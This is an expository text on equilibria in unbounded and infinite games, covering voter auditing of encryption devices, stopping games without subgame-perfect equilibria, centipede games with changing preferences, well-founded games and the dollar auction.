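In Jamroga's unlimited version, the voter picks the round in which she will cast her vote. She can pick any round, however late, but she must pick one. Jamroga mentions the option of letting her audit forever but leaves it for later work. A voter who audits forever never loses her vote to the device, but she never votes either, and if the device stays honest, the repeated audits lower her payoff without limit.

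*Computing Nash Equilibria of Unbounded Games* (Escardo and Oliva, 2012) extended backward induction to games that always end but have no fixed maximum length. Such a game can still lack an equilibrium. Suppose the voter first announces a limit of her choice on the number of rounds, and the game is then played with that limit. Her equilibrium payoff rises a little with every round added to the limit, so she has no best announcement.

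### Fixed numbers and fixed rates

Culnane and Teague's Lemma 1 states that there is no equilibrium in which the voter makes a fixed number of audits. This is true with or without a limit. Suppose there is no limit and she always audits once and then casts. The device will stay honest in round 1 and cheat in round 2, leaving her with −4. If she audited again in round 2, she would catch it and get −2 instead. In practice, voters in an early online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research typically made one audit or none, so a device that had learned this could change almost any ballot that followed an audit.

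The usual advice is therefore to toss a coin in each round to decide whether to audit. Culnane and Teague state in Theorem 1 that this is never part of an equilibrium if the voter always asks the device to encrypt her real choice. Their Lemma 6 extends the claim to every constant audit probability r strictly between 0 and 1.

To test the claim, take a device that cheats for the first time in round i. Play gets that far only if the voter audits i − 1 times in a row, which has probability r^(i−1). She then either casts, and the attacker gains Succ_D, or audits, and he loses Fail_D. His expected payoff is

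r^(i−1) × [(1 − r)Succ_D − r Fail_D].

Culnane and Teague reason that this is highest in round 1, because every delay multiplies it by another r. The device therefore cheats at once, and the voter should audit for certain instead of at rate r. That is correct if the expression in square brackets is positive, but it may also be negative or zero:

| Audit probability r | Attacker's payoff from cheating in round 1 | From first cheating in round 2 | What the device should do | What the voter should then do |
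|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Cheat at once | Audit in round 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Anything | Depends on the device |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Never cheat | Cast at once |

A fair coin completely deters the device from cheating, and a voter facing an honest device has no reason to audit. The fair coin therefore fails here for the opposite reason to the one Culnane and Teague give. Their proof of Theorem 1 leaves out the penalty for getting caught, although their payoff table includes it. With the penalty restored, a fair coin can be part of an equilibrium when Succ_D and Fail_D are equal.

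Lemma 6 fails at one rate,

r = Succ_D / (Succ_D + Fail_D),

which is 0.2 in the example. At this rate the attacker expects 0 whenever the device cheats, and 0 if it never does. He is therefore willing to let it randomise in whatever way would keep the voter auditing a fifth of the time. Since the model assumes that Succ_D and Fail_D are both positive, such a rate always exists.

### An equation in place of a last round

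To complete the equilibrium, we need the device's probability of cheating. The usual procedure would first solve the subgame that follows an honest audit. Kaminski points out that this doesn't help in an infinitely repeated game, because solving an infinitely long subgame is essentially the same as solving the whole game. We can use that similarity here, because after an honest audit the voter is back where she started, apart from the cost she has already paid. If the device cheats with the same probability q in every round, her expected payoff v is the same at the start of every round.

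Auditing costs her c and leads to another round with probability 1 − q, so if she is willing to audit,

v = −c + (1 − q)v, which gives v = −c/q.

She must get the same from casting, since otherwise she would not randomise:

(1 − q)Succ_V − q Fail_V = −c/q.

Multiplying by q and rearranging gives

q²(Succ_V + Fail_V) − q Succ_V − c = 0.

The left-hand side is −c when q is 0 and Fail_V − c when q is 1. The model assumes that an audit costs less than losing the vote, so the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. In the example it is 5q² − 2q − 1 = 0, so q is about 0.690 and the voter's payoff is about −1.449.

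In an infinite game, we need to compare complete plans, because solving such an equation shows only that nobody gains by changing a single round. That was also true of the person in the first section who chose "bad" every day, which was the worst possible plan.

For the attacker, against a voter who audits with probability 0.2:

- Cheating in round 1 gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.
- Waiting until round 2 gives 0.2 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4) = 0.
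- Waiting until any later round i gives 0.2^(i−1) × 0 = 0.
- Never cheating gives 0.

For the voter, each plan can lead to three results, and the table shows how much each contributes to her expected payoff:

| Voter's plan | She catches the device | The device changes her vote | Her vote goes through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast in round 1 | 0 | −2.0697 | 0.6202 | −1.4495 |
| Audit once, then cast | −0.6899 | −0.8558 | 0.0962 | −1.4495 |
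| Audit twice, then cast | −1.1178 | −0.3317 | 0 | −1.4495 |
| Audit forever | −1.4495 | 0 | 0 | −1.4495 |

In the second row, for example, she catches the device in round 1 with probability 0.6899, at a cost of 1. With probability 0.3101 × 0.6899 = 0.2139, the device is honest once and then cheats, which leaves her with −4. With probability 0.3101² = 0.0962, it is honest twice, which leaves her with 2 − 1 = 1.

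Casting later gives the voter the same expected payoff. A voter who puts off casting by one round loses 1 on the audit and has a 31.01% chance of reaching another round worth −1.4495, for a total of −1 − 0.3101 × 1.4495 = −1.4495. A voter who audits forever also loses about 1.45 on average, because she loses 1 per audit and catches the device after an average of 1/q ≈ 1.45 rounds. Neither player can gain by deviating, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium whether or not the rules allow endless auditing. The same strategies apply after every honest audit, so the equilibrium is also subgame-perfect.

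### Why there is no other equilibrium

As in the limited game, both sides randomise in every round of every Nash equilibrium. The voter audits with probability at most 0.2, since otherwise cheating would have a negative expected payoff and the device would not cheat. Staying honest benefits the attacker only if the voter audits and play continues. Suppose he expected a positive payoff at the start of some round. For honesty to be as good as cheating, his expected payoff in the next round would have to be at least five times as high. The same would hold in every later round, so his expected payoff would soon exceed 1, the most he can get. He must therefore expect exactly 0 in every round, which requires the voter to audit with probability 0.2.

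The device's strategy is also unique. The voter's expected payoff in a distant round must lie between −3, which she can secure by casting, and 2. If we set her payoff ten rounds from now to either extreme and work back, her payoff today is −1.449 in both cases. Her payoff today therefore doesn't depend on what we assume about the distant future, so the device must cheat with probability 0.690.

The game has an equilibrium, which removes Culnane and Teague's objection that election authorities could not recommend a sensible audit strategy without one. But the equilibrium is bad for the voter. The device changes her vote 59% of the time, the vote goes through as intended 26% of the time, and she catches the device 15% of the time. Her payoff is −c/q whatever she would gain from a successful vote, so it is always negative, and she would rather stay at home if doing so is worth 0.

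Removing the limit helps her most when audits are cheap. If an audit costs 0.1 instead of 1, her payoff is −0.22 with no limit, but −1.19 in the two-round game, which allows only one audit. Following Jamroga's advice to allow a single audit would then lower her payoff by 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the original example.

### Hiding the real vote

Auditing a ballot reveals what is on it, so a voter who wants to keep her choice secret may fill in a decoy when she plans to audit. But the device may notice if decoys differ from real votes. Culnane and Teague claim in their Theorem 2 that no constant audit rate can be part of an equilibrium even when the voter draws each decoy from the same known probability distribution as her real choice.

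In their proof, the attacker gains by shifting cheating from later requests to an earlier one. The gain is a positive number times the same expression in square brackets, so the proof fails at the same audit rate as Lemma 6. The voter is as likely to request a given candidate when she is about to audit as when she is about to cast, and the device can't learn her real choice from earlier decoys. At r = 0.2, the chance that she will cast is therefore still 80%. If the device cheats with probability 0.690 whichever candidate she requests, the equilibrium still holds.

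Decoys for candidates she would never support are useless. Culnane and Teague prove that, in equilibrium, the device never cheats on such a request, because the request reveals that an audit will follow. A device in her home may have enough information about her politics that only one candidate is plausible. To test such a device, she has to request her real choice and give up some secrecy.

### What repeated coin tosses protect against

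In their coin-tossing protocol, Rojjha and colleagues treat the officials who record the ballots as the potential cheats. They reason that each audit catches a cheating official with probability one half, so k rounds reduce the chance of successful cheating to 2^(−k). But an official needs to cheat only once. If he does so in round 1, he succeeds whenever the coin tells the voter to cast, which is half the time, no matter how many rounds might have followed. Culnane and Teague had warned that simple calculations of the chance of detection can give too much confidence.

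The coin can still protect the voter because of the penalty. With the payoffs above, an attacker who cheats in any round against a fair coin loses on average, so he does best to stay honest. The voter's average payoff x satisfies x = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (x − 1), so she gets 1. If she could commit to auditing slightly more than a fifth of the time, she would get almost 1.75. Neither strategy is part of an equilibrium, because if the device is sure to be honest, she would gain by casting at once.

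### How the limited games approach the unlimited one

As the limit on rounds grows, the equilibria of the limited games approach the equilibrium just found. With a limit of five rounds, the voter casts in round 1 with probability 0.8003 and the device cheats with probability 0.6907, compared with 0.8000 and 0.6899 when there is no limit. The attacker's expected payoff is 0.0013 with the five-round limit and 0 without a limit.

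Jamroga's formula already suggests this result. It gives the voter's probability of casting with N rounds left as (1 − R)/(1 − R^N), which approaches 1 − R, or 0.8, as N grows and R^N goes to zero. Jamroga also shows that in a game with a limit, the voter audits at nearly the same rate in every round except the last if the penalty for cheating is very large compared with the gain. Without a limit, the rate is exactly constant whatever the penalty.

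Truncating an infinite game means cutting it off after a chosen number of rounds. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) show in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* that the subgame-perfect equilibria of infinite games are limits of subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibria of the truncated games, as the horizon grows and epsilon shrinks. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by deviating alone.

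The unlimited strategies come close to an equilibrium even in a five-round game. Suppose both sides use them until the voter has to cast in round 5. She still gets −1.449 whichever round she chooses. The attacker would do best to wait for round 5, but play gets there only if she audits four times in a row, so before play starts this is worth only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. But if play reaches round 5, the device should cheat for certain, so the strategies are not close to an equilibrium in that subgame.

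The limit theorem applies only when events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs. The voting game fails this condition because losing a vote in round 1,000 hurts the voter as much as losing it in round 1. Convergence alone would not have settled the question, so the direct check of every plan was necessary.

### Letting the voter leave after her last audit

A limit on rounds does two things at once. It gives the game a final node, and it forces the voter to cast there. To separate these effects, suppose that in the last round she may either cast or audit the encryption and leave without voting. Leaving is worth 0 to both sides, apart from the cost of her audits and the attacker's penalty if she catches the device. The last round is now a simultaneous game (the voter's payoff is first, without the cost of earlier audits):

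| | Device is honest | Device cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Voter casts | 2, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Voter audits and leaves | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |

With no limit on audits, cheating is no longer safe. If the voter casts with probability p, cheating gives the attacker p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 and honesty gives him 0, so p must be 4/5 to make him indifferent. If the device cheats with probability q, casting gives the voter 2 − 5q and auditing gives her −1, so q must be 3/5 to make her indifferent. Her expected payoff is −1 and the attacker's is 0, compared with −3 and 1 when audits were limited. Cheating was safe in that game because the voter was forced to cast, not because there was a last round.

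No choice in this table is dominated, so Jamroga's procedure of deleting dominated choices would remove nothing. Generalised backward induction can still carry the payoffs of −1 and 0 back to the previous round. The attacker's payoff stays at 0 in every earlier round, so the voter casts with probability 0.8 in every round, including the last. Culnane and Teague's constant audit rate is therefore part of an equilibrium even in a game with limited audits, if the voter doesn't have to cast at the end.

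| Limit on rounds | Voter's payoff if she must cast in the last round | Voter's payoff if she may audit and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.750 | −1.333 |
| 3 | −1.519 | −1.421 |
| 5 | −1.453 | −1.448 |
| None | −1.449 | −1.449 |

Extra rounds help the voter who must cast, because they delay the round in which the device is sure to cheat, but they hurt the voter who may leave, because an honest audit before the last round commits her to another round with a negative expected payoff. If she could leave without auditing first, she would leave immediately and get a payoff of 0.

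### Preparing several ballots at once

Culnane and Teague recommend a different kind of audit, in which the device encrypts k ballots and the voter then picks one at random to cast and audits the rest. If she made this fixed number of audits one after another, the device could safely cheat on the ballot that followed the last audit. Here, though, it has to produce every encryption before she picks which one to cast.

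To escape detection, the device can change only one ballot, and it has to be the one she casts. If it guesses correctly with probability α, cheating gives the attacker

α Succ_D − (1 − α)Fail_D.

When the ballots look alike, α is 1/k. (Culnane and Teague print (k − 1)/k, which is the chance of guessing wrong.) Two ballots are enough in the running example, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5. If the attacker instead gained 4 and risked 1, it would take six ballots to make that payoff negative.

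With two ballots and an honest device, the voter audits once and her payoff is 2 − 1 = 1, far more than in the equilibrium of the one-at-a-time game. But this is an equilibrium only if the audit is compulsory. If she could skip it, she would gain by doing so, and the device could start cheating again. The rules of the voting system therefore have to require the audit, because a single voter can't commit herself to it. Even then, someone has to check the opened ballots properly.

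Secrecy is again a difficulty. If all k ballots contain her real choice, opening the others reveals it. If the others contain decoys, the device may be able to pick out the real one. With the example's payoffs, cheating becomes profitable once α exceeds 0.8. Adding more ballots does not help if the decoys are implausible, because a device with information about her politics can rule them out.

An internet voting system, *D-DEMOS* (2015), avoids this problem by using printed ballots in two parts. Each part matches codes to the voting options, so an attacker can't use the voter's politics to predict which part she will use. She votes with one part, chosen at random, and can audit the other. If an attacker alters one part of each of x ballots and every voter audits, he escapes detection with probability (1/2)^x, or about one in a thousand for ten ballots. Multiplying the probabilities is correct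 here, unlike in a series of rounds with one voter, because he has to guess right separately for every voter. He could also give y voters identical ballots and fill the y − 1 spare places with votes of his own. That goes unnoticed only if all y voters use the same part to vote, which has probability (1/2)^(y−1).

Codes also have drawbacks, according to Culnane and Teague. Voters must trust the authorities to keep the codes secret, and the method does not work for complex ballots.

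## A player who always gains by stopping later

The voting game with unlimited audits had no last round, but it still had an equilibrium. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) describes a simpler game that has no equilibrium. A single player decides in each period whether to stop or continue. Stopping in period t pays 1 − 1/t. This is 0 in period 1, 0.5 in period 2, 0.9 in period 10 and 0.99 in period 100. Never stopping pays 0.

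With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is a plan that does at least as well as every other plan, and no such plan exists here. If she plans to stop in period t, she would get more by stopping in period t + 1. If she plans never to stop, she would get more by stopping in period 2. Randomising does not help. Every possible payoff is less than 1, so the average payoff x of any random plan is also less than 1, and stopping in any period later than 1/(1 − x) gives more than x. If x is 0.95, for example, stopping in period 21 gives about 0.952.

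Osborne's player who could name any number below 1 had the same problem, but she had infinitely many actions at a single node, while this player never has more than two at any node.

### Cutting the game off

Suppose the game ends after period T, where T is at least 2, and the player gets 0 if she has still not stopped. Period T is now a final node, where she gets 1 − 1/T by stopping and 0 by continuing, so she stops. In period T − 1, she would get 1 − 1/(T − 1) by stopping and the larger 1 − 1/T by waiting, so she continues. Waiting is also better in every earlier period, so the backward induction solution is to wait until period T and stop there.

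As T grows, her payoff from this solution rises towards 1, but the plans themselves approach the plan that continues in every period, which pays 0. This is because, in any given period, she continues once T is large enough. In period 50, for example, she continues in the solution of every game with T above 50. No plan pays less than 0, and the only other pure plan that pays 0 is stopping in period 1.

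The limited voting games led to the right answer as the limit on rounds grew, but this example shows why that needed a direct check. The same approach fails here because the payoff jumps from almost 1 for stopping extremely late to 0 for never stopping. If never stopping paid 1 instead, it would be the best plan, and the limited games would lead to the right answer. Such jumps also occur outside invented examples. Flesch and colleagues mention models of price competition, choice of location, auctions and oligopoly in which a Nash equilibrium may not exist because payoffs are discontinuous.

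### Accepting a small loss

The game does have an epsilon-equilibrium for every positive ε. If the player stops in any period t ≥ 1/ε, her payoff is at least 1 − ε. No plan gives a payoff as high as 1, so switching plans would raise her payoff by less than ε. For ε = 0.01, stopping in period 100 is an epsilon-equilibrium, and so is stopping in period 5,000.

To meet the same standard in every subgame, she has to plan for periods she does not expect to reach. If she plans to stop in period 100 but never afterwards, she would get 0 if the game reached period 101. She can fix this by planning to stop in period 100 and in every later period.

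Flesch and colleagues give two reasons for using approximate equilibria. If no exact equilibrium exists, players may reasonably give up a small gain for stability. And the payoffs in a model are often only estimates, so it makes little sense to change strategy for a gain smaller than the margin of error. Both reasons seem fair, but approximate equilibrium gives only a weak prediction here. A tolerance of 0.01 allows every stopping period from 100 on, and a smaller tolerance only moves the start of that range later.

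Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that a game of perfect information has an epsilon-equilibrium in pure strategies, for every positive ε, if its payoffs are bounded and meet a mild technical condition (Borel measurability). But an epsilon-equilibrium, like a Nash equilibrium, can rest on an empty threat. A subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player can gain more than ε by deviating in any subgame. Whether one always exists was an open problem until Flesch and colleagues found a counterexample.

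### A threat that costs almost nothing

It builds on a simpler game by Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille. Alice can stop in even periods, starting with period 0, and Bob can stop in odd periods.

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | −1 | 2 |
| Bob stops | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

Alice most wants the game to go on forever, but she would rather stop it than have Bob stop it. Bob wants Alice to stop the game, but he would rather stop it himself than have it go on forever.

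Suppose first that the game ends after one of Bob's turns, with 0 for both if nobody has stopped. On that last turn Bob stops, because 1 is better than 0. Alice therefore stops on the turn before, because −1 is better than −2. On all his earlier turns, Bob waits for her to stop and gets 2. On her earlier turns, Alice gets −1 whether she stops at once or later. Bob's threat to stop exists only on his last turn, which comes later as the horizon grows, so in the limit he never stops.

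One such limit has Alice stopping on every turn and Bob never stopping. Neither player can gain from a one-shot deviation. If Alice continues once and stops on her next turn, she still gets −1, and if Bob stops, he gets 1 instead of 2. Yet Alice would gain 1 by continuing forever. In finite games, the proof in the first section shows that if a player can't gain by changing any one move, they can't gain by changing many. *Does backwards induction imply subgame perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2017) shows that in infinite games, strategies can meet the backward-induction criterion without being subgame-perfect. The two criteria coincide under extra conditions, for example if each player moves only finitely often.

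Alice will stop only if Bob might, and Bob has no reason to stop if Alice is about to. Solan and Vieille's solution is for Alice to stop on every turn and for Bob to stop with probability ε on each of his. If Alice continues once, she gets −1 − ε on average. If she continues forever, Bob is certain to stop eventually and she gets −2. On his own turn Bob expects

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 2 = 2 − ε,

which is only ε less than he would get by waiting. These strategies are therefore a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium.

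The problem arises when Bob's randomized strategy calls for him to stop. He then has to accept 1 when he could have 2, and he may well refuse. Flesch and colleagues define a stronger concept that requires every action a player might take to be within ε of the best, and they prove that no strategies in this game satisfy it when ε is small. An exact subgame-perfect equilibrium would satisfy it, so the game has no such equilibrium either.

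### A game where approximation fails

In the counterexample, Bob can no longer carry out his threat in a single move. At each node, the player whose turn it is decides who moves next.

- If Alice keeps the move forever from some point on, she gets −1 and Bob gets 2.
- If Bob keeps it forever from some point on, she gets −2 and he gets 1.
- If the move passes back and forth forever, both get 0.

In place of stopping, a player can now keep the move forever, which takes infinitely many decisions. After any finite number of moves, all three results are still possible.

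Suppose the game has a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/7. We can assume ε is positive, because an exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. We derive a contradiction in seven steps.

1. Bob can secure at least 1 in any subgame by keeping the move whenever he has it. His equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 1 − ε in every subgame.
2. Whenever Alice has the move, the chance that she will end up keeping it for good is greater than ε. Otherwise that result would add at most 2ε to Bob's payoff, so the chance that he ends up keeping the move would have to be at least 1 − 3ε. Alice's payoff would then be at most −2 + 6ε. She could get −1 by keeping the move herself, and because 7ε is less than 1, she would gain more than ε.
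3. The chance that the move passes back and forth forever is therefore zero. If it did, it would return to Alice infinitely often, each time with a chance greater than ε that she would end up keeping it.
4. Whenever Alice has the move, the chance that Bob ends up keeping it is at most ε. Her payoff is −1 minus this chance, and she can secure −1. Bob's payoff is 2 minus the same chance, so it is at least 2 − ε.
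5. When Bob has the move, he can hand it to Alice and expect at least 2 − ε. His equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 2 − 2ε, and the chance that he ends up keeping the move is at most 2ε.
6. That chance must in fact be zero. If Bob could end up keeping the move for good, the chance of this would approach 1 as he went on keeping it. But step 5 limits the chance to less than 2/7 at every one of his nodes.
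7. Bob therefore always hands the move back sooner or later. Alice can return it every time and get 0. Her equilibrium payoff is −1, so she gains 1, which is more than ε.

The approach from the simpler game does not work for Bob. Suppose he keeps the move for good with a small probability each time he receives it. Once he has kept it for long enough, he is almost certain to end up with 1, but he could get nearly 2 by handing the move to Alice. A subgame starts at each of those nodes, so this plan cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

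The game does have an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If Alice moves first, she keeps the move forever, and Bob plans to do the same if he ever gets it. She gets −1, but would get −2 if she handed the move to Bob. Bob's plan is an empty threat, like the incumbent's plan to fight in the market-entry game. So some infinite games have no approximate equilibrium without such threats.

### Infinitely many players who move once each

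Alice's most profitable deviations changed infinitely many of her own moves. If each player moves only once, every deviation is a one-shot deviation. *Doing it Now, Later, or Never* (Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues, 2016) studies centipede games in which infinitely many players take turns to stop or continue, each moving only once, and even in these games an equilibrium can fail to exist.

Their main application is to a single person whose preferences change over time. Economists often model such a person as a sequence of daily "selves". In their leading example, a smoker always prefers quitting tomorrow to quitting today, but prefers quitting today to never quitting. The self who decides on day t gets 2 if the smoker quits on a later day, 1 if he quits on day t, and 0 otherwise.

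Backward induction gives a clear answer if there is a deadline. The last self quits, because quitting gives it 1 instead of 0. Every earlier self waits, because it gets 2 if a later self quits and only 1 if it quits itself. As the deadline moves later, these solutions approach "never quit", in which each self gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting.

Without a deadline, the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. In pure strategies there are three cases:

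- If no self would quit, any of them would gain by quitting.
- If exactly one self would quit, the self of the following day would have nobody left to quit after him, so he should quit too.
- If two or more selves would quit, the first of them gets 1 and could get 2 by waiting for the next.

Randomising does not help. A self who randomises must be indifferent between quitting, which is worth 1, and waiting, which is worth 2 times the chance that a later self quits, so that chance must be one half. Suppose the selves of day 5 and day 9 both randomise. Then the chance that somebody quits later must be one half if play continues past day 5, and also one half if it continues past day 9. Both can be true only if nobody quits on days 6 to 9, but the self of day 9 quits with some positive probability. So at most one self can randomise, and the three cases above apply to all the selves after him.

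The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the day-1 self waits, the day-2 self quits, and all later selves would wait. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because the day-3 self would do better to quit if the game reached day 3.

As in Solan and Vieille's game, quitting with a small probability gives an approximate equilibrium. If each self quits with probability ε, the smoker is certain to quit eventually, so waiting is worth 2 and each self expects 2 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the smoker takes 100 days to quit on average. The proof for the finite centipede game does not apply here because it relied on a longest possible run, and the smoker's game can last any number of days.

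All these selves correctly predict what later selves will do. A naive smoker instead believes that today's self also controls later decisions, and so plans every day to quit later but never does.

### Which payoffs guarantee an equilibrium

Cingiz and colleagues prove that these infinite centipede games have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies if the payoffs are upper semicontinuous. Here this means that never stopping is at least as good for each player as any limit of the payoffs from later and later stops. One of their examples is a costly investment in reducing carbon emissions, which may not be worth making if it comes too late. The smoker's payoffs fail the condition because quitting very late is worth 2 and never quitting is worth 0.

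Their proof solves truncated games by backward induction and lets the horizon grow. Some sequence of these solutions has a limit, in the sense that each player's choice eventually stops changing. There are two possibilities:

- Infinitely many players stop in the limit. Each player then needs to look only as far as the next player who stops. Up to that point, the limit matches the solution of some truncated game, in which the player was already making the best choice.
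- Nobody stops from some point on. In the truncated games, players after that point preferred to wait for a stop that came later and later. By the condition on payoffs, never stopping is at least as good as waiting for those late stops, so they are still right to continue. Backward induction then settles the choices of the finitely many earlier players.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In another of their examples, player i gets 1 − 1/(t − i + 1) if play stops at a time t after his turn, and 0 if it stops on or before his turn or never stops. These payoffs jump at infinity, like those in the opening example. Even so, "nobody ever stops" is an equilibrium, because a player who stops on his own turn also gets 0.

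An approximate equilibrium exists if one number B limits the size of every player's payoffs. The proof modifies the game so that each player must stop with at least some small probability. Play is then certain to end, which removes the effect of the jump at infinity, and the modified game has an equilibrium. A player's payoffs never differ by more than 2B, so a minimum stopping probability of ε/(2B) lowers his expected payoff by at most ε.

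If the stakes grow without limit, this can fail. Suppose player i gets 2^i by stopping, 2^(i+1) if somebody stops later, and 0 otherwise. Cingiz and colleagues show that this game has no subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium for any ε. When ε = 1, player i will continue only if he thinks the chance of a later stop is at least about one half, because he can secure 2^i by stopping. This can hold for all later players only if play is certain to stop eventually, since otherwise the chance of a later stop would fall towards zero. But if play is certain to stop, player i loses 2^i by stopping himself, so he can do so with probability at most 1/2^i. From player 2 onward, these limits are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to one half. Play therefore has at least an even chance of never stopping, which contradicts the requirement that it is certain to stop.

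This result depends on measuring every player's losses on the same scale. Dividing player i's payoffs by 2^i turns this game into the smoker's without changing what he prefers. If each player instead accepted a loss of up to 1% of what he could get by stopping, everyone could stop with probability 0.01, as in the smoker's approximate equilibrium.

Approximate equilibria can also fail to exist when infinitely many players have choices other than stopping and continuing. Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues prove in *Perfect information games where each player acts only once* that a class of "frequency-based minority games" has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium when ε is small.

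### Games that always end

This section's examples can all go on forever, but the same problem can arise in a game that must end, as in Osborne's one-move game. The opening example becomes such a game if the player must write down her stopping period in advance and may not write "never". She then makes one decision with infinitely many options instead of infinitely many decisions with two options each.

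A game of perfect information with finitely many players can lack a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if it has at least one of these features. Suppose that every node has finitely many branches but the tree is infinite. Then at least one branch from the first node leads to an infinite part of the tree, at least one branch from the next node does too, and so on. Following these branches gives a play that never ends. This result is Kőnig's lemma. So if every play ends and every choice has finitely many options, the game is finite and backward induction solves it.

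*Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Apt and Simon, 2021) studies games in which every play ends but players may have infinitely many options. One example is the ultimatum game, in which Player 1 claims a share of some good, from 0 to 100%. Player 2 either accepts and gets the rest, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for Player 1 to claim 100% and Player 2 to accept every claim.

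Player 2 is indifferent when Player 1 claims everything, but subgame-perfect equilibrium requires her to accept. If she rejected only that claim, Player 1 could always gain by claiming slightly closer to 100%, so he would have no best claim. The same problem arises if the rules exclude claims of exactly 0 and 100%. Player 2 then gains by accepting any claim, so Player 1 can always claim a little more, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium although it lasts only two moves. It does have Nash equilibria that rest on empty threats, such as one in which Player 1 claims 60% because Player 2 plans to reject anything higher.

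Long games need not cause this trouble, even if their length has no upper limit. In Apt and Simon's bargaining game, Player 1 picks a whole number k of at least 2 and claims the fraction 1 − 1/k. If k is above 2, Player 2 can either reject the claim, which leaves both with nothing, or ask for a better offer, which lowers k by 1. When k is 2, she can accept or reject an equal split. She accepts it, so at every earlier stage she asks for a better offer. Player 1 therefore gets 50% whichever number he picks, so every starting number belongs to an equilibrium, even a million, which would make the bargaining very long.

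Apt and Simon prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in any game of this kind with finitely many possible outcomes. The bargaining game has only two, an equal split and nothing for either player. More generally, an equilibrium exists if every set of payoffs a player could receive has a greatest member. Payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and so on meet this condition, but payoffs of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on do not. The condition ensures that the player at each node has a best action once the equilibria that follow each action are fixed. The original ultimatum game fails the condition but still has an equilibrium, so it is not a necessary condition either.

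The usual procedure would never finish on such games if it solved one node at a time, because it may have to solve infinitely many nodes before reaching the first move. Apt and Simon therefore use transfinite induction, a method of proof that can cover infinitely many earlier cases at once.

### Games with no first move

A game can also have a last move but no first one. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan (2025), in *Games with infinite past*, study games whose stages are numbered …, −2, −1, 0. In one example, a single player chooses 0 or 1 at every stage. Choosing 1 earns her 1/2 at the last stage, 1/4 at the stage before, 1/8 before that and so on, but she gets nothing if she chooses 1 at every stage. She therefore wants to choose 0 exactly once, and as early as possible. Backward induction gives her a rule for every stage, which is to choose 0 if all earlier choices were 1, and otherwise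 to choose 1. But no sequence of choices follows this rule. If she always chose 1, she broke the rule at every stage. If she chose 0 at some stage, the rule allowed it only if every earlier choice was 1, but then it also required her to choose 0 at the stage before. The game has no equilibrium, because she could always gain by moving her single 0 one stage earlier. With continuous payoffs, backward induction can still produce a strategy that no play follows, but Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if which player moves at each stage depends on only finitely many earlier actions. Their proof first finds a suitable sequence of actions and then builds strategies around it.

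## The dollar auction, where the chosen cut-off decides the answer

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar bill, but both he and the runner-up pay their last bids. Bids go up in steps of five cents. Suppose Bob has bid $1.00 and Alice 95 cents. If Alice quits, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and Bob quits, she loses only five cents. But after her bid, Bob would lose a dollar by quitting, and only ten cents if he bid $1.10 and she quit.

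*Competitive Escalation and Interventions* reports experiments with a €10 prize in which most people, including experienced managers, bid more than €10. Whether this is a mistake under game theory depends on how much money the bidders are assumed to have.

### The auction in stop-or-continue form

Lescanne and Perrinel (2010), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, use a simplified version with two players who take turns. A player who continues adds a fixed amount to his or her own bid. Alice moves first and has to exceed Bob's bid, while Bob only has to match hers. With a step of ten cents, which is what it costs a bidder in Shubik's auction to go from five cents behind to five cents ahead, the payoffs in cents are:

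| Turn | Who stops | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | Bob | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | Alice | −10 | 90 |
| 4 | Bob | 80 | −10 |
| … | | | |
| 21 | Alice | −100 | 0 |
| 22 | Bob | −10 | −100 |
| 23 | Alice | −110 | −10 |

On any turn, continuing is 90 cents better than quitting if the other player then quits. Alice gets 90 instead of 0 at the start, and −10 instead of −100 on turn 21. The money already bid makes no difference, because she has lost it either way.

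Continuing can be worthwhile for her even if she isn't sure that Bob will quit. If he quits on his next turn with probability p, continuing once and then giving up if he doesn't quit changes her payoff by 100p − 10 cents on average, which is a gain when p is above 10%.

### What a limit on funds does

Suppose each player has $2.50 and both know it. If they both keep going, Bob matches Alice's 25th bid and she has no money left to answer, so on his last turn he would pay ten cents more to win a dollar. Alice foresees this and would quit on the turn before, so Bob would continue on the turn before that. The same reasoning applies all the way back to turn 1, where Alice quits and Bob gets the dollar for nothing.

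If Alice has $2.60 instead, she can make a 26th bid, which Bob cannot match. By the same reasoning, she is now the one who always continues, and she wins the dollar for ten cents. In *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006) prove more generally that in auctions with fixed steps, the bidder with more money wins immediately, even if both budgets are far larger than the prize and the other bidder values it more.

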